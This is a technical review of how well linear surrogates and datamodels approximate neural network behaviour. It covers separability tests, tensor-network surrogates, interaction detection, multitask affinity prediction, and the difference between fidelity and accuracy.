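The change around N = 2d is abrupt. In 100 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate 100 points for any labeling and 200 points for half of the possible labelings. That share falls below one in a thousand for 250 points and to about three in a billion for 300.

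Whether separability is informative therefore depends on the number of points per dimension. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 features, far too few for a linear boundary to separate the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 if their labels were random, so separability there would be informative. The same is true of Ren and colleagues' perturbations, which have 3,072 dimensions. But a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so if we describe each image by its gradient with respect to all of them, we should expect a linear boundary to separate the training images under any labeling.

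### A feature that a linear probe misses

A puzzle discussed in a forum post shows why the nonlinear comparison is useful. A small network detects whether each of eight features, such as a question, a food or a country, is present in a short text. For each feature, the post compares a linear and a nonlinear classifier, or probe, trained on the 64 activations of one hidden layer. For seven features, both probes had an AUC of about 0.99 or higher. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487, which is no better than chance, and the nonlinear one scored 0.987.

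The network stored "country" along the same direction as "food". A text mentioned food if its activations had a positive projection onto this direction, and a country if the projection was close to zero on either side. The square of the projection predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. Someone using only linear probes would have concluded that the layer contained no information about countries. The network came from a puzzle, so the result shows that such encodings are possible but not that they are common.

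This kind of readout also creates interactions. If the projection is a sum of contributions from two parts, θ₁m₁ + θ₂m₂, its square contains the product 2θ₁θ₂m₁m₂.

### Separability of tangent features

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, tested separability on a network's tangent features, the gradients from which the tangent kernel measures similarity. They trained a small network to tell points on a circle from points in a smaller disc inside it, and it classified all 1,024 training points correctly. They then fitted a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. A flat boundary could not separate the classes using the two raw coordinates, but it classified every point correctly using the tangent features.

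By their formula, the network has 151 parameters and therefore 151 tangent features. Dimension alone can't explain the separability, because by Cover's formula practically no random labeling of 1,024 points is separable in 151 dimensions. But Courtois and colleagues also prove that this test had to succeed. The network's last layer is linear, so its output is W·h(x) + b, where h(x) is the list of last-layer features. The gradient of the output with respect to W is h(x), and with respect to b it is 1. A linear classifier on the tangent features can therefore reproduce the network's output exactly by using W and b as the weights on these features and zero on the rest. Any perfectly accurate network with a linear last layer thus has separable tangent features, regardless of how its training examples interact. Courtois and colleagues present the experiment as a check of this claim, so it isn't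 independent evidence.

In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) repeated the test with a circle and an ellipse. The boundaries from tangent features closely matched the true shapes, and for the ellipse they matched better than those of a nonlinear support vector machine on the raw coordinates. Guo and colleagues reasonably treat separability as a prerequisite for their kernel description of networks, but accurate networks with a linear last layer always meet it.

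For handwritten digits, they used a plot instead. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and mapped its tangent features with UMAP, a method related to t-SNE. The digits it was trained on formed distinct clusters, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 did not. In preliminary experiments, Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP is also highly unstable when points are almost equidistant, so the unseen digits could still be linearly separable.

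To answer this, a classifier would have to be tested on held-out images, not just the training images. Guo and colleagues describe a digit network with at least 75,000 parameters, and the standard training set has about 29,000 images of the digits 5 to 9. If the plot used that network, a linear boundary could probably separate those training images under any labeling.

### Separable labels and linear outputs

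Even a well-controlled separability test checks only whether a linear boundary can separate labels, whereas a surrogate must match a continuous output. Labels can be separable when a linear fit to the output is poor, and a linear fit can be good when labels are not separable. In the two-facts example, m₁m₂, the boundary m₁ + m₂ = 1.5 separates the one mask with output 1 from the other three, but the best linear fit has an R² of only two thirds. A majority vote of many parts is also perfectly separable, with an R² of about 0.64.

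For the reverse case, let each zᵢ be +1 if part i is present and −1 if it is absent, and let

f = 10 + 10z₃ + z₁z₂.

The best linear surrogate fits f almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99. But when part 3 is absent, f is positive only if parts 1 and 2 are both present or both absent, and no flat boundary can separate those cases from the others. Classifying masks by the sign of f would therefore suggest that f is strongly nonlinear.

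A separability test is even weaker evidence for such an explanation of datamodels, because it examines only one trained network. Networks trained on different subsets could all have perfectly separable features even if the margin depended on complicated combinations of training images.

### Adding the pairs

A more direct test is to fit one surrogate with only single terms and another that also has a term mᵢmⱼ for every pair, then compare their R² on held-out masks. If the target is nearly linear, the pair terms should improve the fit very little. For the target m₁m₂, they would raise R² from 0.67 to 1.

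This is practical for context sentences. A document with 32 sentences has 496 pairs, so the larger surrogate has 529 coefficients. With 5,000 ablations, the estimation error is about 12% of the variance the pairs leave unexplained, by the usual approximation for least squares.

CIFAR-10 has far too many pairs of training images to fit an interaction term for each. One could instead divide the images into 20 groups and include or remove whole groups, which leaves 190 pairs and would need perhaps 2,000 training subsets. Subset size would then have a standard deviation of about 5,600 images, compared with 112 when each image is drawn separately, so the test would also reveal curvature over a wider range. But it would miss interactions within a group, and random grouping would dilute interactions between a few near-duplicates.

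A small improvement from adding pairwise terms would not rule out interactions among three or more parts. For a majority vote of three, pairwise terms don't improve the fit at all, because the linear surrogate misses only the product of all three votes. Detecting such interactions also requires checking how much of the remaining error is due to noise.

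## Where do linear surrogates fail, and what does a good fit not show?

Several recent papers fit surrogates with and without interactions to the same runs. The gain from including interactions ranges from almost nothing to more than half of the variance. It is largest when researchers switch a few large blocks of data on and off and some blocks can replace one another.

### How a low-rank surrogate represents joint effects

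A surrogate with a term for every pair, triple and larger set of parts soon has more coefficients than there are training runs to fit them. Heidari and colleagues avoid this with tensor network datamodels, which treat the outputs for all 2ⁿ masks as an n-dimensional table, or tensor, and assume that a small set of numbers generates the whole table.

Their CP (canonical polyadic) version is a sum of R products, where R is the rank. Each product has the form

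(a₁ + b₁m₁)(a₂ + b₂m₂) … (aₙ + bₙmₙ),

so each part multiplies the result by one number if it is absent and by another if it is present. If we set a = 0 and b = 1 for four of the parts, and a = 1 and b = 0 for the rest, the product is m₁m₂m₃m₄. A single product can therefore represent an interaction among any number of parts, and the whole surrogate needs only 2nR numbers.

Low-rank surrogates can also imitate linear ones. The expression

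(1 + εθ₁m₁)(1 + εθ₂m₂) … (1 + εθₙmₙ)/ε − 1/ε

has only two products, but it approaches θ₁m₁ + … + θₙmₙ as ε shrinks.

The tensor-train (TT) version gives each part two small matrices, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent, and multiplies the matching matrices in a fixed order. The running product carries information about the parts so far. For example, with 2×2 matrices it can record whether any member of a set of interchangeable parts has appeared. This requires the interchangeable parts to be next to each other, so the order matters.

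Heidari and colleagues prove that both complementary and redundant data can produce functions of this kind. Suppose a model answers a question only if it has trained on every group of data the question needs. Its average accuracy over several questions then has a CP rank no greater than the number of questions, however many groups each question needs. If a question instead needs at least one group from each of several sets of interchangeable groups, 2×2 matrices in a suitable order are enough.

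### A task with interchangeable training data

To test this, they designed a task with strong interactions. A small transformer starts from a number from 0 to 30 and applies three relations in turn, each adding a fixed amount modulo 31. It has to learn these amounts from its training data. There are ten sequences of three relations, and the output for each is the log-probability of the correct final answer, averaged over all 31 starting numbers.

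The parts are 24 groups of training examples. In each sequence, one relation is always in the training data, while each of the other two appears only in three interchangeable groups, which contain identical examples of it. Each mask includes every group with probability one half, and the researchers trained a new transformer for each mask. They tested the surrogates on 256 new masks:

| Surrogate | Share of variance missed, 512 masks | Share of variance missed, 1,024 masks |
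|---|---|---|
| linear | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| with all pairs | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| with all pairs and triples | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| kernel regression on masks | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| CP | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| TT | 0.19 | 0.07 |

With 1,024 of the roughly 16.8 million possible masks, TT's error was 89% lower than the linear surrogate's, and its R² was 0.93 compared with 0.33. Every surrogate, including the linear one, also had a curve for the number of groups present. Doubling the number of masks barely helped the linear surrogate, so most of its error comes from its form rather than from having too few masks.

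An idealised version of the task gives similar numbers. In it, the output is 1 if the mask includes at least one of the three groups for each of the two relations, and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit has an R² of exactly 0.4. Adding pairs raises it to 0.81, and adding triples raises it to 0.97. About 97% of the pairs' Fourier weight comes from groups that teach the same relation. A random mask includes at least one of any three groups seven times out of eight, so the other relation is usually available, and requiring both seldom changes the output.

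In this idealised version, most of what the linear surrogate misses is therefore redundancy, and very little involves more than three groups. Tensor networks seem to predict better than the surrogate with triples mainly because they are more compact. That surrogate has 2,325 coefficients, one for each set of up to three groups, and the researchers had only about 820 masks to fit them because they used the rest to choose settings.

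The linear surrogate also failed on removals from the full training set. Removing one group doesn't change the training data, because two others contain the same examples. But the surrogate gives useful groups positive weights, so it predicts a drop. Its typical error for single removals was 1.18, compared with 0.56 for a baseline that used only the number of groups. When all three groups for a relation were missing, the linear surrogate's error was 2.74 and TT's was 1.40.

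The linear surrogate was still quite good at choosing data. Heidari and colleagues used each surrogate to rank every possible set of three groups, then retrained on the top-ranked set for each sequence. The linear surrogate's top set covered both relations in eight of ten sequences. TT's top set also covered both in eight when TT was fitted to 1,024 masks, although TT explained far more of the variance than the linear surrogate. The surrogate with triples covered both relations in all ten.

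### Fine-tuning on linked facts

The gain was much smaller in a more ordinary setting, fine-tuning the language model Qwen2-7B on documents that link five sports to five kinds of music. Ten groups of four documents, one group for each sport and each kind of music, were optional, and another 80 documents were always included. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 88 combinations of groups and recorded log-probabilities on 80 test questions.

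The linear surrogate had an R² of 0.579 on held-out combinations, and a rank-5 CP surrogate had 0.668. The CP surrogate therefore reduced the unexplained variance by 21%, compared with 89% in the arithmetic task.

One reason for the difference is that this task has no sets of three interchangeable groups. If a question needs one sport group and its matching music group, the target is m₁m₂, for which a linear surrogate already has an R² of two thirds. Such pairs can't be the whole explanation, because a surrogate designed for the matched pairs scored 0.556 and one with all pairs scored 0.565, both slightly worse than the linear one. With so few combinations, the extra coefficients may add more estimation error than they remove by modeling the interactions.

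Noise probably matters too, since the researchers fine-tuned only once on most combinations. The CP surrogate's R² had a standard deviation of 0.084 across the 15 test splits, which reuse the same fine-tuned models. That is about as large as its lead over the linear surrogate. Averaging CP surrogates of several ranks raised R² to 0.734, so the linear surrogate does seem to miss something predictable, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

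### Whole tasks as parts

*Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) compares the linear multitask surrogate of Li and colleagues with its own method, ETAP. Both predict how much lower a network's loss on one task will be if it learns that task with others rather than alone.

ETAP first trains one network on all the tasks. At each step it uses gradients to estimate how much an update for one task would reduce the loss on another, and it averages these estimates into an affinity score for each pair of tasks. For a group of tasks, it averages the affinities with the target task and converts the result into a predicted gain using a fitted curve. Finally, it fits a linear surrogate, with one weight per task, to the curve's errors and adds the surrogate's output to the prediction as a correction.

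The table shows how the two methods' predictions correlate with the true gains. The last two columns show how well the affinity scores alone predict the gains, with a straight line and with a curve:

| Dataset | Tasks | Training groups | Correlation, linear surrogate | Correlation, ETAP | R², straight line | R², curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (face attributes) | 9 | 32 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
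| ETTm1 (transformer temperatures) | 7 | 21 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Chemical (molecule binding) | 10 | 37 | 0.57 | 0.62 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Ridership (bus passengers) | 10 | 35 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Ayman and colleagues attribute ETAP's lead to interactions that a linear surrogate can't represent. This is plausible for ETTm1, where replacing the straight line with a curve raised R² from 0.18 to 0.68. But the curve transforms a single average, much as a sigmoid turns additive log-odds into a probability, so it doesn't model interactions between particular tasks. A linear surrogate might therefore do much better on ETTm1 if it predicted a transformed gain.

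On the other three datasets, the curve made little or no difference. ETAP's lead there may come mostly from gradient information, which the linear surrogate lacks. That information matters more when training runs are scarce. With seven weights and 21 training groups, the linear surrogate's estimation error on ETTm1 would be about half of the variance it can't explain.

The ETTm1 figures also look inconsistent. ETAP reaches a correlation of 0.64 here with 21 training groups, but elsewhere in the paper it reaches 0.84 on the same dataset with only ten. Ayman and colleagues don't explain the difference.

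### Sparse interactions in a language model's input

*SPEX* (2025) fits interactions among parts of a language model's input. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and uses masks designed to reveal which ones. The number of masks it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square. It reproduced the models' outputs significantly better than linear methods, including LIME, and often better than surrogates that include all pairwise interactions.

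A later method, *ProxySPEX*, reproduces outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately, and needs a tenth as many model runs as *SPEX*. For sentiment classification and image captioning, about 200 Fourier coefficients often did about as well as a much larger set.

*ProxySPEX* also finds that interactions are often hierarchical, which means that when several parts have a joint effect, smaller sets of those parts usually have effects too. This helps explain why a linear surrogate can do fairly well even when interactions are common. It captures two thirds of the variance of m₁m₂ and of m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, which are both hierarchical, but none of the variance of parity, which isn't.

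### What the failures have in common

Heidari and colleagues made similar comparisons for two simple classifiers and for examples in a language model's prompt. The table puts their results on the same scale and uses the largest number of masks in each case:

| Parts | Number of parts | R², linear | R², better of CP and TT |
|---|---|---|---|
| groups teaching arithmetic relations | 24 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
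| groups of sport or music documents | 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| groups of news articles, divided by topic | 10 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| groups of people's movement recordings | 10 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| coin-flip examples in a prompt | 8 | below 0 | 0.54 |

The news case clearly shows how the choice of parts can produce interactions. The classifier sorts articles into four topics. Two topics have three groups of training articles each, and the other two have two each. If a random mask includes each group with probability one half, it leaves out at least one entire topic 57% of the time. The first group included on a topic has a large effect because the classifier would otherwise have no examples of that topic, while later groups only refine what it has learned.

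If each article were a separate part, a random half of the 20,000 would include thousands from every topic. The same classifier would then probably look much closer to linear, as CIFAR-10 networks do when each image is a separate part. So a poor fit depends on how the data is divided into parts as well as on the learning method.

A linear surrogate seems to fail badly only under two conditions. Some parts must replace or depend on one another, and this must affect the output under some masks but not others, with frequent switches between the two. For example, a mask might remove all the parts that could replace each other. When the output is 1 if at least one of k interchangeable parts is present and 0 otherwise, and each part is kept independently with probability p = ½, the best linear fit has an R² of k/(2ᵏ − 1). The R² is the same if the output is 1 only when all k parts are present.

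| k | R² of the best linear fit | Variance missed | Predicted drop when all k parts are removed (true drop: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.063 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.063 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

When an output changes only if all k interchangeable parts are removed, the linear fit to it gets worse as k grows. The output also varies less, because random masks rarely remove all k parts. If this output is one of many effects in a larger system, a set of ten such parts barely lowers the overall R², even though the surrogate predicts almost none of the effect of removing the whole set.

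The number of parts matters less than these conditions. The ResNet-50 that Shah and colleagues studied has 22,720 filters, but interactions still appear to account for almost half of the variance. In the multitask comparison, ETAP improves little on the linear surrogate for Chemical, even though Chemical has only ten tasks.

Heidari and colleagues also tested prompts with four examples drawn from a pool of 500. Kernel regression reduced the typical error by 9% on coin-flip problems and 7% on school mathematics. But we can learn little from this about interactions between examples. Each pair appeared together an average of only about 0.04 times in the 800 prompts used for fitting, so no surrogate could have learned the joint effects of particular pairs.

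The size of the interactions can also change during training. In another experiment, Heidari and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic problems with two to five operators. They split the problems of each length into two halves and trained on all 256 combinations of the resulting eight groups. Because they had every outcome, they could compute the best linear fit exactly. It left about 66% of the variance unexplained at one point in training, but about 22% by the end.

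The two halves of the five-operator problems were complementary around the time the networks learned to solve such problems, but redundant by the end of training. This is probably because one half wasn't enough to learn the skill by the earlier point but was enough by the end. Whether the same data is complementary or redundant can therefore depend on when training stops.

### A score that can't reward interactions

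The linear datamodeling score (LDS) can make a surrogate with interactions look no better than a linear one, because it uses only the sum of the groups' scores. Suppose a model succeeds exactly when it trains on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. By symmetry, every group has the same Shapley value, ¼. If we use these values as scores, the predicted output for every pair of groups is ½, although four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. Because the predictions don't vary, the LDS over these pairs is undefined, even if the surrogate that produced the scores is perfect.

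Heidari and colleagues found a similar loss of information in an eight-group version of their arithmetic task. Kernel regression's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes, but the correlation fell to 0.39 when the researchers reduced the same surrogate to one Shapley value per group. The linear surrogate scored 0.34 either way. Anyone comparing only the LDS, 0.39 against 0.34, would have concluded that modelling interactions hardly helped.

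### Fidelity and accuracy

All these comparisons measure fidelity, or how closely a surrogate reproduces a model's output, not how well the surrogate predicts the quantity the model was trained to predict. *Faithful to What?* compares the two for linear surrogates that take the network's ordinary inputs rather than masks. It measures fidelity with a linearity score λ, the R² between the network and its surrogate, and also tests the surrogate's predictions against the true values.

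On a dataset of medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92, so the surrogate reproduced the network's predictions closely. But it predicted the true costs much less well:

| Model | R² on the true costs |
|---|---|
| neural network | 0.87 |
| linear regression fitted to the true costs | 0.78 |
| linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The unexplained 8% could contain everything that makes the network better than linear regression. Suppose, for example, that the true quantity is L + Q, where L is a weighted sum of the inputs with variance 0.9, and Q is an interaction with variance 0.1 that is uncorrelated with every input. A perfect network predicts L + Q. Its best linear surrogate is L, so λ is 0.9. Linear regression on the true values also gives L, with an R² of 0.9. The network outperforms the regression only because it includes Q, which the surrogate leaves out.

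With enough data, linear regression on the true values finds the most accurate weighted sum, so no linear surrogate can beat it on the same kind of data. A surrogate can therefore have a λ of 0.99 without helping to explain why the network beats linear regression.

In the example, though, the surrogate is exactly as accurate as linear regression, while on the insurance data it is worse. For exact least-squares fits,

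surrogate's squared error = linear regression's squared error + linear part of the network's squared error,

where the last term is the mean square of the best linear fit to the network's errors. The insurance figures put this term at 0.33 − 0.22 = 0.11 of the variance, but the network's whole squared error is only 0.13. Most of the network's error would then be a weighted sum of the inputs, and correcting it would raise the network's R² to about 0.98. It would be surprising if training had left such a simple error in place. The gap between 0.67 and 0.78 may therefore come partly from how the surrogate was fitted or from differences between the training and test data.

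The paper's other main example is about house prices in California. The network was trained on the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity (λ) was about 0.65 both there and in the top tenth, but the ranking by accuracy reversed. In the middle range, the network's typical error was 0.52 and the surrogate's was 0.72. In the top tenth, the network's error was 0.93 and the surrogate's was 0.84. The surrogate may have done better there because a straight line extrapolates more safely beyond the training data.

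Datamodels and context surrogates are meant to predict what a model does, so fidelity is the right goal for them. But a faithful surrogate also reproduces the model's mistakes. In a context surrogate, a large weight on a sentence means that the sentence made the model's answer more probable, whether or not the sentence or the answer is true.

### Weights as explanations and causes

Reading a surrogate's weights as causes is risky when its inputs vary together, as they usually do in ordinary data. Suppose a network outputs x₁² and ignores x₂, but in the data x₂ is nearly equal to x₁². A linear surrogate will fit the network very well by putting almost all its weight on x₂. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the network depends on x₂, although changing x₂ alone would never change the network's output.

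Surrogates fitted to random masks avoid this problem because each part is present or absent independently of the others. The best weight for a part is then its average causal effect over the masks, rather than its effect in the complete system.

This limits what a weight can explain. At p = ½, two context sentences each get a weight of ½ whether the model needs both or either one is enough, so the weights can't show whether the model could do without one of them. Similarly, a weight near zero may belong to an irrelevant part or to one of many interchangeable parts.

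One can check a conclusion about a context sentence by removing that sentence, and then all similar sentences, from the full context. This takes only a few extra runs of the model. Each check of a conclusion about training data requires retraining the model, usually several times to average out the noise.
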